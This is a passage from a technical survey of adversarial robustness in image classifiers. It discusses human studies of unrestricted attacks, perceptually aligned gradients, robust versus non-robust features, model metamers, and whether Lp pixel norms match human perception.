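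They proposed a definition that others can test. Start from an image $x$ that has one correct label and that the model classifies correctly. Change it to $x'$ by some method that no $L_p$ bound on the pixels describes. Then $x'$ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. The label that people most often give to $x'$ is the one they most often give to $x$.
2. The model gives $x'$ a different label.
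3. People's average rating of how real the altered images look is within a tolerance $\Delta$ of their average rating for real images, $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]| \le \Delta$.

Song and colleagues' images fall outside this definition because they have no original.

To test the third condition, Fazlija and colleagues recruited people online and screened them for colour blindness. They then explained common ways of editing images and kept only the recruits who picked out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), plus six images included to check attention. A total of 346 people completed the study.

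Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points in either direction between the two averages. An ordinary significance test would have been unsuitable because it could miss a difference if there were too few raters. They tested three colour attacks, including Bhattad and colleagues' cAdv, and the three diffusion attacks, all against an adversarially trained network.

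| Attack | Type | Success against the model | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

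None of the six attacks passed. AdvPP was the least noticeable, but its gap was still more than five times the tolerance, and it fooled the model only 8.1% of the time. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the model does not correlate with how well it escapes notice. In their figures, however, the correlation between success and the gap is about 0.7. This may indicate a trade-off, but six attacks are too few to settle it.

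The result for cAdv is hard to reconcile with Bhattad and colleagues' claim that people struggled to spot it. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a robust network forces the attack to make larger changes, and that papers may choose flattering examples. Bhattad and colleagues' workers also had only three seconds with each pair. Fazlija and colleagues' raters knew what kinds of edits to look for and had shown they could find them, so they would miss fewer than someone glancing at a web page.

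The six attacks may still be valid, because the study tested the third condition but not the first. Raters judged whether an image looked modified, not what it showed. Fazlija and colleagues also attribute the third condition to Brown and colleagues and to the 2021 competition, but Brown and colleagues' judges would have accepted an obvious composite as long as it clearly showed a bird, and the competition's organisers expressly allowed "large and visible modifications". In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the study tested whether the images were non-suspicious and found that they were not. A harasser who needs only a content-preserving change could still use an image of a lizard with strange red colouring. ACA is the doubtful case because its images resemble the originals only vaguely and often show the main object in an abstract form, so people might well disagree about the label.

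Human judges can therefore settle whether an attack is valid. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of one study at about £215 per attack, which is affordable for a test but far too expensive for adversarial training. They also tried automatic substitutes. Standard measures of image quality ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order from people, with Natural Color Fool, the most conspicuous, first. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the images would have cost at most about $5 per attack. It classified 96% of the real images as real and detected about nine in ten of the altered images from four of the attacks. It detected 29% of those from AdvPP, which people also found hardest to spot.

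## The case for norm-bounded training as a source of human-like features

Human judges are too expensive to use in adversarial training, whereas checking that a change lies inside a norm ball takes almost no computation. This is a practical reason to keep training on norm balls. From 2018, an MIT group that included Mądry made a more ambitious case, arguing that networks trained on norm-bounded perturbations learn features closer to the ones people use, which would be valuable even if nobody attacked the networks.

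### Input gradients as pictures

The input gradient has one number for every value in the image, so a researcher can display it as a picture of the same size. The strongest spots mark the pixels that most affect the loss. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made such pictures for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They rescaled the values and cut off the extremes but did no other processing. The pictures look like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones they show edges and other parts of the object that a person would also consider important. Later papers use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for input gradients that look to people like features of the class.

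Tsipras and colleagues also used gradients to change images far beyond the norm bound used in training. An ordinary network soon mislabels the changed image, which still looks like the original with added noise. With an adversarially trained network, the same procedure produces an image that often looks to people like an example of another class. Blending this image with the original gives a smooth and fairly plausible transition between the two classes.

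The proposed explanation is that a small norm ball contains changes that people ignore, and adversarial training penalises a network whose answer depends on them. The network can't rely on a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, because an attacker can change it within the norm bound, but it can rely on the outline of a dog, which is much harder to erase.

### A data model in which robustness costs accuracy

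Tsipras and colleagues made this precise with an artificial dataset. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each example has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \ldots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

Let $p = 0.95$, so the first feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is almost pure noise, with its mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, one of these features is nearly useless alone, but their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it will favour the average over the first feature.

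An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The average then has mean $-0.03y$, as if the example belonged to the other class, and a classifier that relies on the average is right about 0.1% of the time. The first feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, and a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

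The trade-off applies to every classifier on this dataset. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$. For example, suppose a classifier errs on 1% of clean examples. In 95% of cases, the attacker starts with an example whose first feature is correct and shifts it to look just like a genuine example of the other class whose first feature is misleading. Such genuine examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can mislabel at most a fifth of them. But it labels the attacked example correctly only when it would mislabel the genuine one. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$. With 96% standard accuracy, the limit is 76%.

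The training method determines which features the classifier uses. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a support vector machine, a standard linear method, scores above 99% on clean examples and below 1% under attack, while its adversarially trained version scores $p$ on both. More data does not remove this trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because it comes from the data distribution.

Photographs may not be like this dataset. People seem to recognise objects accurately and robustly, which suggests that good robust features exist. Tsipras and colleagues replied that some models beat people on benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training examples, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar tension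 among 18 ImageNet models. On its fitted curve, the L-infinity change needed to fool a model falls by about half as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%.

### Generating images and inverting representations

If a robust network's gradient points towards real features of a class, an attack on the network can double as a drawing tool. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated an image of class $y$ by drawing a blurry starting image $x_0$ from a normal distribution fitted to that class and then solving

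$$x = \underset{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\min}\ L(x', y)$$

with projected gradient descent. This is the usual attack with a chosen label. With small modifications, it also filled in missing parts of photographs, turned horses into zebras, sharpened low-resolution images and converted sketches into realistic pictures. The classifier that generated the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate.

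Santurkar and colleagues compared their ImageNet pictures with those of BigGAN, a leading generative adversarial network at the time. Their pictures had a better Inception Score (259.0 against 233.1) but a worse Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. Santurkar and colleagues suspected that their pictures scored well because they were essentially adversarial examples, which tend to work on other networks too. The Fréchet Inception Distance is probably the fairer test of realism because it compares generated images with real ones. The method also depends on what the classifier has learned. One network trained to tell horses from zebras under an L-infinity budget seems to have relied on the background, which made its "translations" of one animal into the other worse.

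Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked inside the network. They took the activations of the layer just before the output as the network's representation $R(x)$ of an image. Then they started from an image $x_1$ and changed it until its representation matched that of an unrelated image $x_2$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2.$$

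With an ordinary network, the result had nearly the same representation as $x_2$ but still looked like $x_1$, whereas with a robust network it came to look like $x_2$. This happened even when Engstrom and colleagues started from random noise or chose $x_2$ from a class that the network had never seen. They could not match the robust representation while staying close to $x_1$. The image had to move much further than the budget used in training, so training within a small ball had affected the network's behaviour far outside it. They also raised activations one at a time. In robust networks, each activation produced the same recognisable feature from different starting images.

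They described adversarial training as a way to impose a prior, an assumption built into the learning process about which features are acceptable. Convolutional layers also impose a prior, because they encode the assumption that moving an object across the picture doesn't change what it is. Under this reading, $\epsilon$ controls how strongly the designer insists that the network ignore faint changes, and no longer represents an attacker's effort.

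Researchers still use robust networks this way. Diffusion models can use a classifier's gradient to steer each denoising step towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) proposed using a robust classifier for this, because the gradient of an ordinary one tends to point towards imperceptible, meaningless changes. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adopts the same idea. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to measure distances between images when searching for changes that would alter a classifier's decision.

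### Robust and non-robust features

The drawing experiments show what robust networks respond to but leave open what ordinary networks see in the noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the noise contains real information about the label. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

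$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The 10,000 weak features in the artificial dataset are of this kind.

To separate the two kinds in CIFAR-10, they rebuilt the training set. For each training image, they took a different random image and altered it until a robust network's representation of it matched the network's representation of the training image. They gave the altered image the training image's label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's representations.

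| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third network gained considerable robustness from the data alone, without any attacks during training. Its accuracy at the larger budget was less than a third of the robust network's, so the rebuilding was far from perfect.

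In their second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image within an L2 budget of 0.5 until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. In one version, the wrong label depended only on the true class, so all the dogs might become "frogs". Every label in this version looks wrong to a person, and a network that learned the visible content perfectly would call every dog in the test set a frog and score 0%. The network trained on these images scored 43.7% on the correctly labelled test set, where guessing gives 10%. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, it scored 63.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, the corresponding scores were 64.4% and 87.9%.

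The network could only have learned the correct classes from the small perturbations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs. This helps explain why the same adversarial example often fools several networks, since they will have learned some of the same patterns. An ordinary network is not malfunctioning when it uses these patterns, because it was trained to predict labels and the patterns help it do so.

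Some adversarial examples have a different cause. In a response that Ilyas and colleagues cite, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, or blind spots of one particular set of weights. Goh, another respondent, found that robust features leak slightly into the randomly labelled dataset and can account for a small part of the accuracy of a network trained on it. This objection does not apply to the dogs labelled "frogs", because their robust features point to the wrong answer.

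### Why the gradients align

Ilyas and colleagues also studied two classes with normal distributions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and with the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier's gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it favours directions in which the data vary little, even if the classes hardly differ there. Suppose that $\mu = (1, 0.1)$ and that the variances are 1 and 0.01. The classes differ mostly in the first direction, but the gradient points along $(1, 10)$, about 79° away from $\mu$. Training against L2 perturbations replaces $\Sigma$ with

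$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the attacker's budget. The classifier behaves as if the narrow direction were noisier than it is. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the angle falls to about 35°, and the gradient looks much more like the difference between the classes.

Networks may not need to be trained on attacks to develop perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in networks with randomized smoothing, which uses Gaussian noise instead of attacks. They took this as support for the conjecture that aligned gradients are a general property of robust classifiers. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a theoretical reason by showing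 that training with Gaussian noise implicitly includes an objective that aligns gradients.

Srinivas and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). Photographs occupy a thin region, or manifold, of the space of all possible images. A small step along the manifold leads to another plausible photograph, while a step off it mostly adds noise. For a small step $v$, a class score $f(x)$ changes by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot v$. If the score barely changes for steps off the manifold, the gradient has almost no component in those directions. The gradient then lies mostly along the manifold and looks like a change to a photograph.

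This explanation makes it less puzzling that such a crude distance works. Most directions in pixel space lead off the manifold, and the norm only has to make the network insensitive to enough of them. It can do this without matching human judgement in detail. Random noise also falls mostly off the manifold, which fits Kaur and colleagues' result.

In principle, aligned gradients don't guarantee robustness. Alignment describes only the gradient's direction, and a well-aligned gradient can still be so large that a tiny step changes the label. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Ganz and colleagues tested the relationship by training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients, which did make them more robust.

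### Model metamers

Most of this evidence consists of pictures that researchers examined themselves. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran controlled tests with people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some stage of a network, though it may look quite different to a person. To make each one, Feather and colleagues started with white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the activations matched. They then asked people to assign it to one of 16 categories.

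The metamer test is the converse of a test of adversarial robustness. A robust network must give the right label to every image that people cannot distinguish from the original. To pass the metamer test, a network must treat images as equivalent only if people would put them in the same category. A network can pass either test and fail the other, because one that resists changes people ignore may also ignore changes they notice.

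For all ten ordinary networks in the first experiments, people's accuracy fell to near chance on metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in every case, although those from late stages never became fully recognisable. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. This need not conflict with Kaur and colleagues' finding, because smoothing uses much larger noise. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical L2 length of about 194, compared with the L2 budget of 3 that Ilyas and colleagues used on Restricted ImageNet.

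More robust models did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. The correlation was 0.73 across all the visual models, but this mainly reflected the gap between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet with similar robustness. One removed fine detail before shrinking its internal images, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex and added noise to their responses. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often. Something about adversarial training helps, but robust accuracy is not a measure of how human-like a network has become.

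Other networks also recognised the metamers of adversarially trained models more often than those of ordinary models. Feather and colleagues concluded that adversarial training removes some of an individual network's peculiarities, which would make its features more human-like without teaching it anything specific about people.

### Where robust networks and people disagree

Images designed to control robust networks can also affect human behaviour. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo among the evidence for this. In other experiments, such images affected activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, and robust networks gave stronger control than ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues point out that partial overlap between networks and people would be enough to produce these effects,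 so the effects don't show that both draw the boundaries between classes in the same places.

To test the boundaries, they took four robust ImageNet classifiers, trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and searched the inputs of BigGAN for images that each pair of networks confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a total of 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image. The other nine people's choices predicted an individual's answer about 85% to 87% of the time, while the two networks' choices predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

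These last figures look worse than they are. The two networks always disagreed, so exactly one matched each answer and the average over each pair had to be 50%. One network could still have matched people's answers much more often than the others. In a simulation in which people's choices followed one of the four networks, that network reached about 86% to 88% agreement. With people's actual choices, no network came close to that level, even on images that all ten people classified the same way.

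Seventeen other robust networks that played no part in making the images give a fairer estimate of the general gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more. Reznik and colleagues did not compare these networks with ordinary ones, so their results do not rule out that adversarial training helps. They cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the robust network when its answer differed from an ordinary network's.

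*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a broader comparison, between all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and the images that people would confidently put in that class. The opposite question, whether networks that resemble people more are also more robust, has no single answer either. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the answer depends on the kind of resemblance.

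Training with a crude distance can therefore stop a network from using many features that people don't use. It cannot specify which features should replace them, and it does not directly constrain where the boundaries between classes fall outside the norm balls around training images. Training may work better when the distance is measured in a more suitable space. Feather and colleagues also trained speech-recognition networks, adding perturbations either to the raw sound wave or to a cochleagram, which represents sound roughly as the inner ear does. People recognised metamers significantly better when they came from networks trained with cochleagram perturbations, although many from those networks' late stages remained unrecognisable.

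## Does Lp distance match what people see?

Papers on image classifiers often limit the norm of a perturbation and call the perturbation imperceptible. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with an Lp norm on pixels. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, half used it because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason.

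The assumption combines two claims. The first is that a small norm is sufficient for invisibility, meaning that people can't see any change with a small norm. If this is false, the defender may be training a network to ignore changes that people can see. The second is that a small norm is necessary, meaning that every invisible change has one. If this is false, an attacker can make invisible changes outside the ball that the defender trained on.

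### A shift of one pixel

If the left half of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image is black and the right half is white, moving the edge one pixel to the left turns one column of 32 pixels from black to white, so 32 × 3 = 96 values change from 0 to 1. The L-infinity distance is 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. The L2 distance is $\sqrt{96} \approx 9.8$, almost 20 times the common budget of 0.5. Few people would notice the difference without comparing the two images closely.

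Slightly rotating and shifting a photograph can also move it far in Lp distance without changing what people see in it. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the example of two CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43. People still see a dog and a horse, but a network classified them as a cat and a truck.

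Enlarging the ball to include the shifted edge doesn't make it match what people see, because an L2 ball of radius 9.8 also lets the attacker change every value in the image by about 45 steps out of 255. The same ball contains an image with 32 white dots scattered over the black half. The dots change 96 values by 1, exactly as the shift does, and Lp norms ignore where the changes are, so the two images are equally far from the original for every $p$.

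### Equal distances and unequal appearance

Researchers in image processing knew about this weakness before adversarial examples became a popular subject. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean squared error: love it or leave it?*, showed images at equal L2 distance from an original that differed greatly in how distorted they looked. Five years earlier, they and two colleagues had proposed an alternative called structural similarity, or SSIM. It compares small patches of two images by their mean brightness $\mu$, their contrast (the standard deviation $\sigma$) and how well their patterns match (the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$):

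$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_3}.$$

Identical patches score 1, and the small constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ prevent division by zero.

Suppose a patch of sky has mean brightness 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05. Adding 0.1 to every value makes the patch lighter but preserves its pattern. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the patch by about the same L2 distance but obscures the pattern. Ignoring the constants in the SSIM formula, the score is about 0.98 for the lighter patch and 0.33 for the noisy one.

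SSIM can also score similar images too low and different images too high. Sharif and colleagues calculated a score of only 0.36 for the horse and its slightly rotated copy. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with a different actor's face swapped in, but 0.87 against a copy with some noise added.

### Small changes that mislead people

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online to test whether a small norm is enough to make two images perceptually similar. They showed different versions of the same images to separate groups and asked each person to label 25 images using ten classes. They asked for labels rather than similarity judgments because images can be similar in many ways. If two groups disagreed about what an image showed, the two versions could not be perceptually similar.

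One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool a network but not people, and a third saw images altered to mislead both. The networks were the adversarially trained models that Mądry and colleagues had released for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

For L0, a member of the team edited MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor while checking the network's answers, and tried to change as few pixels as possible. The edits altered 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784. For L2 and L-infinity, the researchers used gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 images, aiming for high SSIM in the second group and low SSIM in the third at the same distance. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

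| Norm and size of change | Unaltered images | Altered to fool only the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4.5% to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the edited digits were nearly as confident as people who saw the originals (4.19 versus 4.47 on a five-point scale), so the edits had apparently produced clear pictures of other digits. On CIFAR-10, confidence fell from above 4 to about 3, which suggests that the edited images were hard to read.

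The L0 changes were comparable in size to those in earlier attacks, but the CIFAR-10 changes were large by current standards. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the common budget of 0.5, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to mislead people at lower thresholds. They also stress that published attacks may well have produced imperceptible changes, but argue that the norm alone did not guarantee this.

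### Which measure comes closest

People can notice that an image has changed long before they would give it a different label, so Sen and colleagues measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. Participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation until they could just see it. They did this for ten perturbation patterns on each photograph. Sen and colleagues enrolled 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

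If people judged changes to a photograph by some Lp norm, all just-noticeable changes would have the same norm. Changing $s$ values by $a$ steps each gives a norm of $a\,s^{1/p}$, so two patterns with the same $s$ should become visible at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is. Sen and colleagues compared two changes to the cat image, each altering 288 red values, with one scattered across the image and the other around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps and the change around the eyes at 37, which is evidence against every $p$.

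In the panda image, participants noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 steps, but a change to the whole image only at 9.5, although it altered nearly nine times as many values. If perception followed any Lp norm with finite, positive $p$, they would have noticed the whole-image change first. Sen and colleagues suspect that the border of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

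Both halves of the assumption fail for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 in these data. The median participant could see the square on the panda at 6 steps, which is within the budget. Many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even at the maximum of 128 steps, which is 16 times the budget. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would exclude the square at 6 steps, but it would also exclude more of the changes that people don't notice.

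Sen and colleagues also rejected SSIM, distances between the internal activations of a neural network, and the earth mover's distance, which here measured how much work it takes to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's. Of the measures they compared, the L3 norm varied least across all the just-noticeable images, though it still varied considerably. This ranking depends partly on their choice to put the measures on a common scale by dividing each distance by the distance from the original photograph to an all-black image. Three photographs are also too few to make a strong case for L3.

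L2 did much better in Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues' *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019). They applied six gradient-based attacks at five strengths to twelve ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered images. Eighteen people saw each one beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Fezza and colleagues compared the average ratings with three norms and fifteen measures of image fidelity. A rank correlation close to 1 means that the images fall in nearly the same order by that measure as by average rating.

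| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion), the best of the fifteen | 0.973 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 |

L2 and PSNR have the same score because PSNR is a rescaling of L2. For images with $n$ values between 0 and 255, PSNR equals $20\log_{10}(255\sqrt{n}/\|v\|_2)$, so it always ranks images of the same size in the same order as L2.

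Fezza and colleagues concluded that Lp norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible a perturbation is. Their results support this for L-infinity but hardly for L2, which ranked the images better than thirteen of the fifteen alternatives, though it was near the middle by ordinary correlation. L-infinity may have done badly because it gives the same score to a perturbation that reaches the limit in one place and one that reaches it everywhere.

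The two studies are compatible. Fezza and colleagues' images ranged from apparently untouched to badly damaged, and all the damage came from similar attacks on pixel values, so a measure could do well just by tracking the amount of damage. None of the images had been shifted, and none had changes confined to an animal's eyes. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a different mix of attacks and found that L2 agreed with people much less well than LPIPS did.

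Another approach is to ask people instead of using a formula. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) generated a batch of altered images, showed a person only those that the network misclassified, and had the person pick the ones closest to the original. An evolutionary search used these choices to generate the next batch, so it didn't need a numerical distance for each image.

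To test whether different people would choose alike, 20 students and researchers were shown ten source images, each with up to 20 altered versions, and asked to pick the five closest to the source. On average, a participant differed from the group's average selection by 0.73 of the five choices, while a selection by L1 distance differed by 1.18. L1 was therefore a slightly worse guide than a typical participant. The test was narrow, because the altered versions came from a search that already favoured images close to the source.

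### Small perturbations also influence people

All these studies treat human judgement as a fixed reference, but adversarial perturbations influence people too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once. They gave each network an initial layer that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does. They showed the perturbed images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations had an L-infinity size of 32/255, which is visible, but people with no time limit generally still named the right animal.

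Any perturbation can make a brief glimpse harder to interpret, so Elsayed and colleagues added the same perturbation upside down as a control, which kept its size but broke its match with the picture. People made more errors with the original perturbation. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report this experiment again and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (a 95% interval), with a Cohen's d (the difference measured in standard deviations) of 0.66. In another test by Elsayed and colleagues, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the perturbation's target class more often than chance.

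Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2 and 16 steps out of 255. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side, differing only in their perturbations, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. On average, 53% to 57% of people's choices matched the networks', compared with the 50% expected by chance.

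To test whether participants simply preferred the less distorted picture, the researchers ran one experiment in which they perturbed one version of an image towards one class and the other version towards a second, then asked about each class in turn. The answers changed with the question, which a general preference for one picture can't explain. At the smallest budget, people in this experiment agreed with the perturbation 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images agreed 85.3% of the time. Cohen's d at this budget was about 0.2 in all three experiments.

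The effect on people is real but small, and it appears only when the task gives them little other information. When participants classified single images, they made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) also calls Elsayed and colleagues' effects small and asks for more controls and replications, since other studies comparing how people and networks judge adversarial images have had conflicting results. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could anticipate the labels that machines would give to a wide range of such images, including patterns like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that this agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice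 of images and answers. Neither dispute changes the finding that small perturbations rarely cause people to misname an object.

A human reference therefore has to specify the task and the viewing time. People may notice a change that would never alter their label, and a change of two steps can slightly bias a forced choice without altering what they think the picture shows. A reference based on human labels also cannot reveal every human error. Elsayed and colleagues could judge hurried answers wrong because people with more time answered correctly. They note that showing that people with unlimited time are wrong would require a better source of correct answers than human labelling.

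### Stealth, labels and security

This evidence refutes the narrow claim that an Lp ball contains all the changes people cannot see and no others. Researchers whose threat model relies on stealth therefore have to show their images to people, as Sharif and colleagues recommend, as well as report a norm.

Goodfellow's use of the ball to label images is less affected, because it allows visible changes as long as the correct label stays the same. The hand-edited digits show that changes within an L0 budget of a few per cent of pixels can alter the correct label on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 results raise the same concern about large L2 and L-infinity budgets, but they don't establish that labels change at the usual ones.

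The security objection doesn't depend on which measure is best. Borji argues that a system should withstand a perturbation whether or not anyone can see it, because nobody can check every input to a system that runs at scale.

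## Can a small perturbation change the correct answer?

Researchers score a model inside a norm ball by giving every point in the ball the label of the image at its centre. This is only one way to define an error, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares three definitions that papers have used. In the table, $C$ is the model's answer, $c$ is the correct answer, and $x'$ is an altered version of $x$.

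| Definition | $x'$ is an adversarial example if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | $C(x') \neq C(x)$ |
| Corrupted instance | $C(x') \neq c(x)$ |
| Error region | $C(x') \neq c(x')$ |

All three definitions agree if the model classifies $x$ correctly and the correct label is the same throughout the ball. If the correct label changes somewhere in the ball, only the third definition identifies the model's real mistakes. Robust accuracy uses the second because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, perturbed images usually have no labels of their own.

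### Invariance-based adversarial examples

When a perturbation changes the correct label, a model can go wrong by keeping its original answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, called inputs that cause this error invariance-based adversarial examples. They built an ImageNet classifier that could run in reverse. It converted an image into an equally long list of numbers and used only 1,000 of them, one per class, to choose the label. They combined the 1,000 class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

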